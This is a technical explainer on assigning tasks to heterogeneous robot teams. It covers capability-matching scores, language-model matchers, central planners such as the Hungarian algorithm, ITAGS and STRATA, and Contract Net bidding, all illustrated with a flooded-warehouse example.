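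Liu, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Optimizing the Efficacy of Spatio-Temporal Task Allocation*, object to fixed minimum requirements. They argue that even experts struggle to specify them for complex tasks, and that a threshold treats any surplus as worthless and any deficit as complete failure. The valve example supports the point about surplus, since both rovers exceed the requirement but R is about twice as fast. They instead use a function that turns the capabilities assigned to a task into a performance score between 0 and 1. On each of 50 simulated emergency problems, a planner using such functions found a better assignment than ITAGS without a longer schedule. However, the planner was given the true functions, and ITAGS doesn't try to exceed the requirements. The result shows how useful accurate functions would be, but a team would first have to learn them. Liu and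 colleagues tested the learning step separately by trying groups of robots in a disaster simulator and recording how well each group did.

### Grades for matching words

The formulas don't help when the agent and the task use different words for related things. For this, programs that match software services use an ontology. Paolucci, Kawamura and colleagues (2002), in *Semantic Matching of Web Services Capabilities*, defined four grades for comparing a requested output with an offered one. Here they are for a vocabulary in which a methane reading is a kind of gas reading, and a gas reading is a kind of environmental reading:

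| Grade | Condition | Requested | Offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The terms are the same, or the request is an immediate subtype of the offer | Methane reading | Gas reading |
| Plug-in | The offer is more general by more than one level | Methane reading | Environmental reading |
| Subsumes | The request is more general than the offer | Gas reading | Methane reading |
| Fail | Neither term includes the other | Gas reading | Photograph |

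An agent that advertises "gas reading" is an exact match for a request for "methane reading" because Paolucci and colleagues assume that a provider who advertises a category commits to every immediate subtype of it. The assumption doesn't extend to distant subtypes, so an agent that offers environmental readings gets only a plug-in grade. A subsumes match ranks lower because the offer covers only part of the request. This order isn't right for every request. A provider that offers only cars gets the low grade, but it fully satisfies someone who would be happy with any vehicle.

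The program finds a service's best match for each requested output and uses the worst of these matches as the overall grade. A service that provides one requested output perfectly but lacks another therefore fails. The program also checks that the requester can supply every input the service needs, but uses the input grade only to break ties. Requesters can set a minimum grade. This minimum and the ranking give providers less to gain from claiming that a service does everything.

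*Towards a Graph-Based Approach for Web Services Composition* (2013) turns the grades into 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Adding these points can remove the protection against missing outputs. A service with one exact match and one failure would score 3, the same as a service with one plug-in match and one subsumes match, even though the first can't deliver every output.

*A Software Framework For Matchmaking Based on Semantic Web Technology* (Li and Horrocks, 2003) added an *intersection* grade for compatible descriptions where neither includes the other. Li and Horrocks also found that extra information in a description can make matching worse. Their example advertisement for computers included the seller's name, Georgia. A buyer who has never heard of Georgia can't include that name in a request, so a suitable offer could get no better than an intersection grade. They solved this by moving buyer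 and seller details out of the part the program compares. In a test with up to 1,500 artificial advertisements, their program answered each request in under 20 milliseconds once it had sorted them all.

### How much the choice of method matters

In October 2026, Weiner and Korpan published a comparison of ten fixed methods and two that use a language model. The fixed methods were the seven in the formula table, weighted shortfall and two more versions of rule-based scoring. The *loose* rules only subtract points. The *balanced* rules reject a robot for critical failures of payload, reach, manipulation or battery duration, and the *strict* rules can also reject it over communication, safety, environment or navigation.

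The study generated construction robots of six types, such as cranes and excavators, and tasks of eight types. It varied the size and make-up of the team, the number of tasks and the size of the site. All ten fixed methods scored the same robots and tasks. Adding different types of robot improved the best available match. Adding more robots also improved it, but the methods then differed more often on which robot was best.

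Five tests checked whether the fixed methods behave as a measure of meeting requirements should.

| Expected behaviour | Methods that failed |
|---|---|
| The score rises when a required capability improves | None |
| A robot that is at least as good in every way doesn't score lower | None |
| An easier requirement doesn't lower the score | Euclidean and cosine, in 98.55% of cases |
| An irrelevant extra capability doesn't change the score | Euclidean, cosine and Jaccard, in every case |
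| Losing a critical capability lowers the score | None |

Passing a test on generated cases doesn't prove that a method always behaves this way. In the valve example, plain Euclidean distance also breaks the first two rules. It ranks R below S even though R is better on both measures, and giving S a stronger arm would worsen its score. Weiner and Korpan's version compares many more features, which may be why it passed.

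They also changed the robots' capabilities by up to 20% and recorded how often each method kept the same top robot.

| Method | Same top robot |
|---|---|
| Strict rules | 90.2% |
| Loose rules | 86.4% |
| Balanced rules | 85.6% |
| Shortfall | 75.8% |
| Weighted shortfall | 73.2% |
| Jaccard | 71.9% |
| Cosine | 68.7% |
| Coverage | 68.0% |
| Fuzzy | 65.0% |
| Euclidean | 65.0% |

Euclidean scores changed less than any others, by 0.0028 on average, yet the top robot changed in more than a third of tasks. A tiny change can reverse the order of two robots with nearly equal scores. An engineer who looked only at the change in scores would therefore mistake the least stable method for the most reliable.

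Part of the strict rules' lead probably comes from tied scores of zero, which the rules gave on every assembly task and in 99.8% of the pairings for scaffolding. When every score is zero, a program that picks the highest still returns a robot, perhaps just the first in the list.

Agreement between the fixed methods also depended on the task. For lifting items, they agreed on the top robot, usually a crane, only 43.2% of the time. For laying bricks, agreement fell to 18.5%, and different methods chose assembly robots, bricklayers or cranes. So the choice of method matters most when several kinds of robot could do the job.

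The main limit of the comparison is that no robot carried out any of the tasks. The five tests show which methods are stable and which behave sensibly when a requirement changes, but not which scores predict success, so a method could pass them all and still choose robots that fail.

### Language models as matchers

A language model can infer a task's requirements from a description with no table of requirements. Weiner and Korpan tested this with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model. The model either gave each robot a single overall score or rated several capabilities separately and then combined the ratings. They ran each version ten times on the same ten robots and ten tasks, and then tried paraphrased task descriptions.

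| | One overall score | Separate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Same top robot with identical wording | 85.3% | 62.2% |
| Same top robot after paraphrasing | 63.0% | 40.0% |
| Ties for first place | 64% | 24% |
| Typical variation in a score (standard deviation) | 0.074 | 0.041 |

Compared with giving one overall score, rating capabilities separately made the scores more stable but the choice of robot less stable. This comparison unfairly favors the overall score because it produced many more ties. If a program always breaks a tie in the same way, the choice looks stable even though the model scored the robots equally.

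Paraphrasing lowered agreement by about 22 percentage points in both versions. The rest of the disagreement would probably have occurred anyway, since the model often changed its choice even when the wording stayed the same. These percentages are rough because they come from only ten tasks.

The model's rankings correlated most with those of the balanced rules (rank correlation 0.59) and hardly at all with the Euclidean ones (0.03). This suggests that it was judging whether robots met the requirements, not just how similar the descriptions were. But it chose the same top robot as any given fixed method at most 26% of the time. This may be partly because the model had less information. It didn't get the robots' locations or the full list of requirements, so it had to infer what each task needed.

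A model may do better with a structured catalogue. *CRAFT-AI* (Fathi and van de Venn, 2026) describes an agent that turns a factory request into a numbered list of requirements and matches them to a catalogue of components. It then looks for a working example of each component in 12 existing factory simulations and leaves out any component without one. In one test, a user asked for a curved conveyor and a sensor that reads RFID tags. The agent reported that it had no example of the conveyor and warned that the sensor wouldn't detect the raw material, which carries no tags. After the user changed both, it produced a valid design. It handled the other four test tasks on the first attempt. Five tasks are too few to estimate an error rate, and the automatic checks covered the structure of each design, not whether the production line would work.

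*AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,759 software agents from public platforms and ran candidates on 2,952 specific tasks, for 66,740 runs in total. A language model graded the results, and its judgements matched human ones in 96.67% of a sample of 500. The best search method compared the task with the agents' descriptions, but on average only 37.5% of its top five agents counted as able to do the task. For broader goals, the best figure was 23.1%. These figures may be slightly too low, because the study ran only 20 candidates per task and could have missed other capable agents.

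Wu and colleagues also gave agents short trial tasks and added the answers to the information used to rank them. On 100 broad goals, this improved the quality of the top five for three ranking models, but only by 0.4% to 1.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the top five got 2.7% worse while the top ten got 0.7% better. The trials helped most when the agents' answers differed clearly, since a trial that every agent passes doesn't help rank them.

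### Using the check in practice

Hard rules suit requirements an agent must meet for the task to be possible and safe, such as having an arm to close a valve. The threshold also has to be reliable. If 40 N is a guess, a hard rule might reject the only robot that could do the job, so it would be better to test the valve or flag the robot for a person to review. Preferences belong in the score. If a camera counted for a quarter of a rule-based score for the valve task, R would get 1 and S, which meets the other rules but has no camera, would get 0.75.

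If no agent passes the hard rules, the program should report that none is feasible and list the requirements each one failed. An operator can then relax a mistaken requirement, borrow a robot or split the task. If the program instead returns the first robot in a list where every robot scores zero, the operator won't see these options.

A small difference in scores shouldn't decide an assignment by itself. The planner can check whether the difference matters by repeating the scoring with each capability changed by its likely error. Shortfall is zero for both rovers on the valve task, so they look equally suitable. But if their true grip and reach were 20% below their descriptions, S would have 36 N and 0.72 m and couldn't close the valve, while R would have 48 N and 0.96 m and still could. R is therefore the safer choice as well as the faster one. If the test keeps reversing the order of two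 agents, the planner can treat them as tied and choose by travel time, battery charge or cost.

No one has shown which score best predicts a robot's success, so the score is worth storing with the outcome of every task. After enough tasks, the team can check whether robots with higher scores succeed more often. The records will mostly cover robots that the planner chose, so the team will learn little about low-ranked robots unless the planner occasionally assigns them tasks.

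When a language model chooses the agent, it makes sense to apply the hard rules in ordinary code first. A comparison such as 45 N ≥ 40 N doesn't need a model, and removing agents that fail the rules prevents the model from choosing a drone to close a valve. If the requirements exist only as free text, the model can first extract them into fixed fields, which a person or program can check before any matching.

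The model should then get every task in the same format, with the same field names and units, because a change of wording may change its choice. It should score the candidates several times, say five. If R comes first in all five runs, the choice is at least stable. If R wins three and S wins two, the planner should treat them as nearly tied. But repetition only reduces random variation, so if R's description leaves out its arm, the model may reject R all five times.

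## Assign tasks and form groups with a central planner

After the feasibility check, a planner knows which robots can do each task and roughly how well, but it still has to decide who does what. In the simplest arrangement, one program holds all the descriptions and makes every assignment. This central planner can compare whole plans, so it can give a task to the second-best robot when the best one has more important work. (Robots can also settle assignments among themselves, for example by bidding.)

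### Easy and hard problems

Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, sort assignment problems by three distinctions:

- **Single-task or multi-task robots (ST or MT).** Each robot does one task at a time, or some can do several at once.
- **Single-robot or multi-robot tasks (SR or MR).** Each task needs exactly one robot, or some need a group.
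- **Instantaneous or time-extended assignment (IA or TA).** The planner only hands out the tasks at present, or it also plans what each robot does later.

This gives eight classes, and only one of them is easy.

| Class | Example in the warehouse | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ST-SR-IA | Each robot takes one of the three tasks | Easy |
| ST-SR-TA | Each robot gets a queue of tasks | NP-hard |
| ST-MR-IA | R and S carry the pump while D takes photographs | NP-hard |
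| ST-MR-TA | R and S carry the pump after finishing other tasks | NP-hard |
| MT-SR-IA and MT-SR-TA | Each robot can film and measure gas at once | NP-hard |
| MT-MR-IA and MT-MR-TA | Groups patrol, and each robot watches for several hazards | NP-hard |

The easy class has an algorithm that always finds the best answer in polynomial time, but small cases of the NP-hard classes can also be quick to solve. Three robots can form only 7 groups, so a program can try them all, but twenty robots can form more than a million. Planners can shorten the list by ruling out unrealistic groups, such as any with two robots more than 50 metres apart.

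Even the easy class gets harder if tasks arrive one at a time and a robot can't switch once it has a task. The planner can then give each new task to the best free robot. Gerkey and Matarić measure success by *utility*, the expected quality of the work minus the resources it uses. They note that this rule achieves at least a third of the utility that a planner would get if it knew all the tasks in advance, and that no rule without that knowledge can guarantee more.

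The eight classes also assume that tasks are independent, which is often false. Korsah, Stentz and Dias (2013), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*, therefore added the ways in which one assignment can affect another. Their taxonomy, iTax, has four levels:

- **No dependencies.** Reading the gas takes R 5 minutes whatever else happens.
- **In-schedule dependencies.** A robot's cost for a task depends on its own other tasks. R's drive to the valve is shorter if R has just read the gas next to it.
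- **Cross-schedule dependencies.** The cost also depends on other robots' schedules. R can't lift the pump until S arrives.
- **Complex dependencies.** The planner must also choose how to split the job. The team could bring one heavy pump that needs two rovers, or two small ones that need one rover each.

### One robot for each task

The easy class fits in a short integer program, which is an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Let cᵢⱼ be the minutes that robot i needs for task j, and let fᵢⱼ be 1 if the robot can do the task and 0 if it can't. The unknown xᵢⱼ is 1 if the planner gives task j to robot i and 0 otherwise. The planner minimises the total time Σcᵢⱼxᵢⱼ under these constraints:

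- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every task j, so exactly one robot does each task.
- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every robot i, so no robot gets two tasks.
- xᵢⱼ ≤ fᵢⱼ, so no robot gets a task it can't do.
- xᵢⱼ is 0 or 1.

Gerkey and Matarić's version maximises utility and has no separate feasibility constraint. It gives a robot a utility of 0 for any task it can't do. This discourages impossible pairs but doesn't forbid them, because the assignment with the highest total may still include one if the other pairs are valuable enough. In a table of minutes, a 0 would be worse because the armless drone would appear to be the fastest robot at closing valves.

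The warehouse has only three feasible assignments with one task per robot:

| Ceiling | Gas | Valve | Total | Last task ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, 4 min | S, 8 min | R, 7 min | 19 min | 8 min |
| D, 4 min | R, 5 min | S, 15 min | 24 min | 15 min |
| R, 9 min | D, 6 min | S, 15 min | 30 min | 15 min |

A *greedy* planner picks the robot-task pair with the shortest time in the table, removes that robot and task, and repeats. Here it assigns the ceiling to D (4 minutes) and then the gas to R (5 minutes), which leaves the valve to S. The total is 24 minutes, 5 more than the best plan.

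When the aim is to maximise utility, greedy assignment always achieves at least half of the best possible total. It has no such guarantee when the aim is to minimise total time. If S needed 150 minutes for the valve, the greedy plan would take 159 minutes in total and the best plan would still take 19.

The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the best plan without listing every assignment. It starts by subtracting the smallest number in each row from the whole row. In the warehouse table, it subtracts 4 from the ceiling row, 5 from the gas row and 7 from the valve row:

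| Task | D | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0 | 5 | cannot |
| Gas | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Valve | cannot | 0 | 8 |

It then does the same for each column. Columns D and R already contain a 0, so only column S changes, by 3:

| Task | D | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0 | 5 | cannot |
| Gas | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Valve | cannot | 0 | 5 |

Finally, it looks for a set of zeros with exactly one in each row and column. Assigning D to the ceiling, S to the gas and R to the valve gives such a set, so this is the best plan.

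The subtracted numbers add up to 4 + 5 + 7 + 3 = 19, so every complete assignment costs 19 plus whatever remains in the cells it uses. No cell is negative, so no assignment can cost less than 19. The greedy plan costs 24 because it uses the cell with 5 remaining.

In larger tables, the zeros may not allow a complete assignment at first. The algorithm then covers all the zeros with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible and finds the smallest uncovered number. It subtracts that number from every uncovered cell, adds it to every cell where two lines cross, and looks again for a complete assignment.

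An exact method is fast enough for almost any team. Gerkey and Matarić solved random problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second, on a computer that was already modest in 2004. Problems with tens of robots took less than a millisecond. They note that many robot football teams used greedy rules to reassign roles about ten times a second, although an exact method would have been quick enough. They also cite anecdotal evidence that greedy rules do very well on typical robot problems, so the gain from an exact method may often be small.

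### Least work or earliest finish

If water is rising, the time at which the last task ends, called the *makespan*, may matter more than the robots' total working time. To minimise the makespan, the planner adds an unknown T, requires that Σⱼ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ T for every robot, and minimises T instead of the total.

If each warehouse robot does one task, both aims lead to the same plan. All three robots have to work, and S can't finish any task in less than 8 minutes, so the 8-minute finish is the best possible. The answer changes if a robot may do several tasks in a row. Ignoring the time to drive between them, the planner now has these options:

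| Plan | Total work | Last task ends |
|---|---|---|
| D: ceiling. R: gas, then valve | 16 min | 12 min |
| D: ceiling, then gas. R: valve | 17 min | 10 min |
| D: ceiling. S: gas. R: valve | 19 min | 8 min |

The plan with the least work assigns every task to the robot that does it fastest, but R has to do its two tasks one after the other. This plan would suit a team that is low on battery charge. The plan with the most work finishes first because all three robots work at once.

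Adding the pump changes which plan is best again, because carrying it takes both rovers. Both are free after 12 minutes in the first plan, 7 in the middle one and 8 in the last. If carrying the pump takes more than 2 minutes, the middle plan finishes everything soonest, although it was best on neither measure without the pump. A planner that assigns the three small tasks before considering the pump would miss this plan.

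### When capabilities add up

To assign a group, the planner has to work out what its members can do together. STRATA, the framework from Ravichandar and colleagues, does this with the matrix product Y = XQ. Q is the trait matrix, and X records how many robots of each type go to each task. Y then holds the total of every trait at every task. If R and S go to the pump, its row in Y is just the sum of their rows:

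| | Camera | Gas sensor | Grip | Reach | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 | 60 N | 1.2 m | 8 kg |
| S | 0 | 1 | 45 N | 0.9 m | 6 kg |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 105 N | 2.1 m | 14 kg |

The payload total is useful for the 12 kg pump, but the reach total is meaningless. Suppose a valve is 2 m from the nearest place where a rover can stand. Neither R nor S can reach it, even though their reaches add up to 2.1 m, because R's arm ends 0.8 m short and S's ends 1.1 m short.

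STRATA converts traits that can't be added across robots, such as speed, to a 1 or a 0. A type of robot gets a 1 if its average for the trait meets a minimum that the user sets. The sum is then the number of robots in the group that meet the minimum. For the 2 m valve, both rovers get a 0, so the planner can determine that neither is suitable.

*Modeling and Optimizing the Provisioning of Exhaustible Capabilities for Simultaneous Task Allocation* takes the lowest value in the group instead. This is right if every member has to meet the requirement, as when a whole group has to keep up a certain speed. It is wrong if one capable member is enough. For a valve 1 m away, the lowest reach is S's 0.9 m, so the rule would reject the pair even though R can reach the valve alone. No single rule works for every task:

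| Rule | Suitable when | R and S together |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Members share a load | 14 kg payload |
| Lowest value | Every member must meet the requirement | 0.9 m reach |
| Highest value | One capable member is enough | 1.2 m reach |
| Count | The task needs a certain number of capable members | 2 gas sensors |

The rule for combining a trait across agents can differ between tasks. Two robots pulling a cart together can add their traction, but if each has to climb a wet ramp alone, each needs enough traction of its own. So the task description should include the rule along with the required amount.

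With the rule in place, the integer program needs only small changes to handle groups. A task can now have several robots, and the group's total for each additive trait must be at least the required amount. *Resource-Aware Adaptation of Heterogeneous Strategies for Coalition Formation* also allows a task to have several alternative sets of requirements. For example, a team could search an area with slow robots that have wide sensor coverage or fast ones that have narrow coverage. The program chooses the alternatives and the robots together, so it can account for the needs of other tasks. If the team can't meet all the requirements, the method stops enforcing them and minimizes the mismatch instead. The result can be a useful starting point for an operator, but the planner should mark it as infeasible.

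Ravichandar and colleagues tested whether it is better to record how much of a trait each robot has than only whether it has the trait. They simulated 100 problems with 1,000 robots of five types and eight tasks. STRATA found an acceptable assignment in 79 problems when it had to match the requirements exactly and in 85 when it could exceed them. An older yes-or-no method found one in 10 and 16 problems. The test favours STRATA, because the tasks required amounts and the older method used a rounded version of them. In a simulated game of capture the flag, both sides had the same 12 players but assigned roles differently. Over 500 runs, STRATA's side won significantly more often than it lost, both against the older method and against random roles. However, the researchers had first worked out by trial which mix of traits suited each role.

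### The chance that a group is strong enough

The payloads of 8 and 6 kg may not be exact. Suppose R's true payload varies around 8 kg with a standard deviation of 0.8 kg, S's varies around 6 kg with a standard deviation of 0.6 kg, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Their total payload then has a mean of 14 kg and a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 kg. The pump's 12 kg is two standard deviations below the mean, so there is about a 98% chance that the total is high enough.

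This figure depends on the errors being independent. If both payloads fall for the same reason, such as wet grippers, the standard deviations add up to 1.4 kg and the chance drops to about 92%. It also assumes that the weight can shift to whichever rover has strength to spare. If each rover has to carry a fixed share, both must be strong enough separately:

| How the weight splits | Chance of success |
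|---|---|
| It shifts freely between the rovers | 98% |
| R carries 7 kg and S carries 5 kg | 85% |
| Each carries 6 kg | 50% |

An even split gives only 50% because it puts S exactly at its average limit. The assumption about where the rovers hold the pump therefore matters more than any other, and a planner that only adds up payloads can't account for it.

The size of a group also affects its uncertainty. STRATA multiplies the variance of a trait by the square of the number of robots of that type. This is right if the robots all share the same error, for instance because the data sheet is wrong. If their errors are independent, the variance grows only in proportion to the number of robots, and STRATA's formula can make a large group look far less reliable than it is. For 25 robots with a variance of 3 each, the formula gives 1,875 instead of 75.

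It seems natural to prefer the more predictable group, but that can be a mistake. Rudolph, Chernova and Ravichandar (2021), in *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, show that it depends on whether the group's average meets the requirement. Compare two pairs of robots with the same average total of 14 kg:

| Pump | Standard deviation 1 kg | Standard deviation 2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 kg | 98% | 84% |
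| 15 kg | 16% | 31% |

The predictable pair is better for the 12 kg pump, but an average performance isn't enough to move the 15 kg pump, so the less predictable pair has the better chance with that one. Rudolph and colleagues built a planner that maximises the chance of success for the task most likely to fail. In 100 simulated problems, it generally did better than planners that ignored variation in performance or always avoided it, but took about 3 seconds instead of 0.4.

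Their planner treats all failures alike, which is reasonable if a failed attempt does no harm. But if the rovers might drop the pump on a gas pipe, a 31% chance of success is too low to justify trying, and the planner should report that the team needs another robot.

### Choosing the group, the schedule and the route together

A planner could choose the groups first, then schedule the tasks and finally plan the routes. The trouble is that a good group may turn out to have no route to the task, or may be busy until much later. Neville, Messing and colleagues (2021), in *An Interleaved Approach to Trait-Based Task Allocation and Scheduling*, describe ITAGS, which checks all three as it builds the plan:

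1. It starts with no robots assigned.
2. It lists every allocation that adds one more robot to a task.
3. For each of these, it calculates what share of the required traits is still missing.
4. It builds a schedule. Two tasks that need the same robot can't overlap, so the scheduler tries different orders and keeps the one that finishes soonest. A motion planner checks that the robots can reach their tasks and how long the trips take.
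5. It discards any allocation that has no possible schedule or route, and scores the rest on both the missing share and the length of the schedule.
6. It continues from the allocation with the best score until nothing is missing.

For the pump, the missing share is 100% at the start, 33% after adding R (4 of the 12 kg are still missing) and 0% after adding S. R can't move the pump alone, but adding it lowers the missing share, so the search still reaches the right pair.

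Neville and colleagues first varied how much weight the score gave to schedule length, using 105 simulated emergency problems with 6 to 12 robots and 12 to 45 tasks. More weight produced shorter schedules but slowed the search. The search solved every problem at all settings except the one where the score ignored the missing traits altogether. There it solved only 7.5%, because adding a robot usually lengthens the schedule and so worsens the score.

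They then compared ITAGS with a version that chose groups first and scheduled afterwards. That version took 17% more computing time, and its schedules were 168% longer on average. It tended to give most tasks to the strongest robots, so fewer tasks could run at once. The same thing happens in the warehouse if R reads the gas and closes the valve because it is fastest at both.

In a third test, with 20 robots and 40 tasks, ITAGS assigned every task in all 50 problems. Two other planners, CCF and CFLA2, assigned 56.4% and 32.4% of the tasks on average. ITAGS took 11.5 seconds, compared with 34.3 for CCF and 153.6 for CFLA2. This comparison is less even, because CCF assumes that every extra robot speeds up a task, which is false when a robot that can carry only 5 kg doesn't help move a 10 kg object, and CFLA2 looks ahead to deadlines, which these problems didn't have. The comparison with the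 step-by-step version is better evidence for planning everything together, because those two programs were otherwise the same.

ITAGS stops at the first complete allocation it selects, which may not be the best one. It also adds up every trait, so it would send R and S to the valve that neither can reach, unless an engineer removed reach from the sum and checked it separately.

TRAITS, the planner that takes the lowest value for some traits, uses a similar search but also accounts for supplies, battery charge and deadlines. On 300 simulated problems, it took 201 seconds on average, compared with 31 for ITAGS. Its plans met every constraint, while plan feasibility averaged 51.7% for ITAGS. The comparison isn't fair to ITAGS, which doesn't model some of the constraints tested, but it shows how often plans can fail when the planner leaves those constraints out.

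### Abilities that only a group has

Sometimes adding up the traits of a group's members doesn't describe what the group can do. *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering* (Martin, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rescue that needs a drone to find the victim and a ground vehicle to bring them out. A drone alone is worth 0, a drone with a vehicle is worth 100, and a second drone raises this to 120 because the search is faster. The planner takes a value for every possible team as input instead of calculating it from traits.

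Planners that move one robot at a time fail on these problems. If a task needs three robots, moving the first one brings no benefit, so the planner never assigns all three. Trying every combination isn't realistic either, because ten robots and five tasks already allow about 60 million assignments (6¹⁰, since each robot can take any task or none).

Martin and colleagues instead split the problem into small clusters, usually with at most six robots and three tasks. A cluster of that size has at most 4,096 possible assignments (4⁶), so the planner can find the best one. It then breaks up the clusters, forms new ones and repeats. Each robot stays in the same cluster as its current task, so the current plan is always one of the options and the total value never falls from one round to the next.

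It can get stuck, however. With clusters of this size and teams of up to three, Martin and colleagues' proof only guarantees that no change to a single robot would improve the final plan. A better plan that moves two robots at once might still exist. In practice the method did much better than that. On 500 problems with ten robots and five tasks, it found the best possible plan at least 99% of the time. For 50 robots and 25 tasks, the researchers gave each method two seconds and compared its result with the best plan that any of them found:

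| Method | Average value |
|---|---|
| Iterative clustering | 99.6% |
| Simulated annealing (random changes, with fewer bad ones accepted over time) | 97.8% |
| Group auction | 96.0% |
| Each robot joins the team where it adds most | 71.7% |

The last row shows that moving one robot at a time gives worse results. The other results are close, so clustering's main advantage over the auction is speed, since the auction still had no plan after half a second.

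The method requires the value of every team in advance, and the simulation supplied exact values. Outside a simulation, these would have to be estimates based on experience or trials. Estimating is easy for the pump, since R or S alone is worth nothing and the pair is worth the whole task. With ten types of robot and many kinds of task, estimating the values could be more work than the planning itself.

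### Rules about order and place

People often add rules that have nothing to do with a robot's abilities. For example, if a spark could ignite leaking gas, no robot may turn the valve until another reading shows that it is safe. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for rules about what must hold over time. In LTL, part of this rule is G(closed → measured), where G means "at every moment", so whenever the valve is closed, someone must already have measured the gas.

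This rule changes which warehouse plan is best. If S reads the gas, R has to wait 8 minutes before starting on the valve and finishes after 15 minutes. If R reads the gas itself, it finishes both tasks after 12 minutes, so the plan that was slowest without the rule is now the fastest.

*Event-Driven Sleep-Wake Scheduling for Heterogeneous Robots under LTL Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles such rules separately from the choice of action. Whenever a robot finishes something, a filter removes every next action that would break a rule, and a neural network chooses among the rest. If an ordering rule blocks everything useful the robot could do, the robot sleeps until a task is completed that may unblock it. The researchers trained the network without any rules, so adding or changing rules doesn't require retraining.

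They tested it on simulated deliveries. The largest problems had 36 robots, 100 tasks and ten rules, which either banned a robot from a place or required one task before another. These are the average results:

| Method | All tasks done, no rule broken | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with filter | 100% | 21.2 |
| Greedy choice with filter | 100% | 25.8 |
| Genetic algorithm | 2.2% | 55.9 |
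| Neighbourhood search | 0% | none |

The greedy planner, which always chose the action with the shortest trip, followed every rule too. So the filter enforces the rules, and the network shortens the finish time by about 18%. With 60 rules, the gap shrank to about 12%. The neighbourhood search ignored the rules while it searched, so its failure isn't surprising. Li and colleagues didn't test an exact solver, so it is unclear how much better the best possible plan would be.

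The system also lets an operator write rules in ordinary language, which a small language model translates into LTL. The model translated 99.5% of simple commands correctly and 92.4% of long, complicated ones. A person has to confirm each translation, which matters because the filter would enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one.

### Exact solver, heuristic or learned policy

If each task needs one robot and each robot does one task, an exact method finds the best plan in under a second, even for a large team, so there is little reason to use anything else.

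For forming groups and scheduling, an exact solver still makes sense when the team is small. Integer-programming solvers can stop early and report how far the current plan could be from the best one. If a solver has a 20-minute plan and has proved that no plan can take less than 19, the operator knows that more computing would save a minute at most. Heuristics such as ITAGS and iterative clustering don't provide this bound. An engineer can roughly estimate their quality by comparing them with an exact solver on small problems, as Martin and colleagues did, but a heuristic that works for ten robots may do worse with a thousand. The number of tasks also affects computing time, and in tests of TRAITS, adding tasks increased it much more than adding robots did.

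A learned policy makes most sense when a team faces the same kind of problem many times, has a good simulator to train in and needs each decision quickly. Hard limits should be enforced outside the network, as Li and colleagues do with a filter. A greedy planner with the same filter is also worth testing first. On their largest problems, the greedy planner used about 4 seconds of computing per run and the network about 30, so the network is only worthwhile if its shorter schedule saves more time than the extra computing takes.

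Better optimisation doesn't help much if the input is wrong. The planner can check whether an error would matter by calculating how far a number would have to change before another plan became better. With one task per robot, the 19-minute warehouse plan stays the best unless S can close the valve in under 10 minutes instead of 15. This margin is wide enough that timing S more precisely wouldn't be worth the effort. If the margin were half a minute, timing S again would be better than buying a faster solver.

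Planning time also matters if the robots are waiting. TRAITS's average of more than three minutes is fine for a plan that someone prepares the night before. In a flooding warehouse, it would be better to start with a quick plan and replace it only if the solver finds one that saves more time than switching takes.

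## Assign tasks by bidding and local agreement

A central planner needs data from every robot and a working connection to each one. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) notes that central methods give near-optimal plans but often rely on stable communication. In the warehouse, thick walls could cut the planner off from a rover. The planner is also a single point of failure, because no robot gets a new task if the planner's computer stops. If the robots belong to several companies, the owners may not want to reveal their costs or let someone else's program control their robots.

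An auction needs less shared information because each robot works out how much effort a task would take it and sends only that number. The resulting plan is usually worse, since no program compares all the possible assignments.

### The four messages of the Contract Net

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how an agent with a task (the *manager*) can find an agent to do it (the *contractor*). These roles apply to one task at a time, so a contractor can split its task and become the manager of the parts. If P, the planner in the warehouse, needs a gas reading, the exchange goes like this:

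1. **Announcement.** P broadcasts a short description of the task, the eligibility rules (must have a gas sensor), the information a bid should contain (minutes needed) and a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Each eligible robot compares the task with the other announcements it has received and decides whether to bid. D bids 6 minutes, R bids 5 and S bids 8.
3. **Award.** P chooses R and sends it what it needs to start, such as the coordinates. P doesn't have to wait for the deadline if an early bid is good enough.
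4. **Report.** R sends the reading. For a longer task, it could also send interim reports.

A bid can describe the bidder instead of naming a price. In Smith's example, a network of sensors tracks vehicles, and each bid lists the bidder's position and sensors. The manager picks a set of bidders that covers its area with a good mix of sensors, while the bidders prefer the nearest manager because communication is easier.

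Vidal notes in *Contract Net Task Allocation* that the standard protocol doesn't specify how to calculate a numerical bid, and suggests using the *marginal cost*. This is the cost of the robot's current tasks plus the new one, minus the cost of the current tasks alone. A robot already driving to the valve can then bid very little for a reading next to it.

P may also get no bids, and the right response depends on why. Smith lets a manager ask robots to reply immediately with their reason for not bidding. If every robot is busy, P can wait and announce the task again. If every robot is ineligible, waiting won't help, but P can check whether its rules are too strict. Robots may also reply that they ranked the task too low to bid on it.

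Bids are binding in this protocol, and a robot can have several open at once. If R bids 5 minutes for the gas and 7 for the valve and wins both, it finishes the second task after 12 minutes, so at least one bid was too low. Letting R refuse an award would prevent this but would require at least one more message per contract. If R breaks down, the manager can notice and announce the task again. Any agent can be a manager, so no single failure stops all negotiation, but each contract still depends on its own manager.

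### The order of the announcements

Suppose P auctions the three warehouse tasks one at a time, the fastest robot wins, and each robot can take only one task. The result depends on the order:

| Order of the auctions | Winners | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Gas first, then the others in either order | R gas, S valve, D ceiling | 24 min |
| Ceiling, gas, valve | D ceiling, R gas, S valve | 24 min |
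| Valve, ceiling, gas | R valve, D ceiling, S gas | 19 min |
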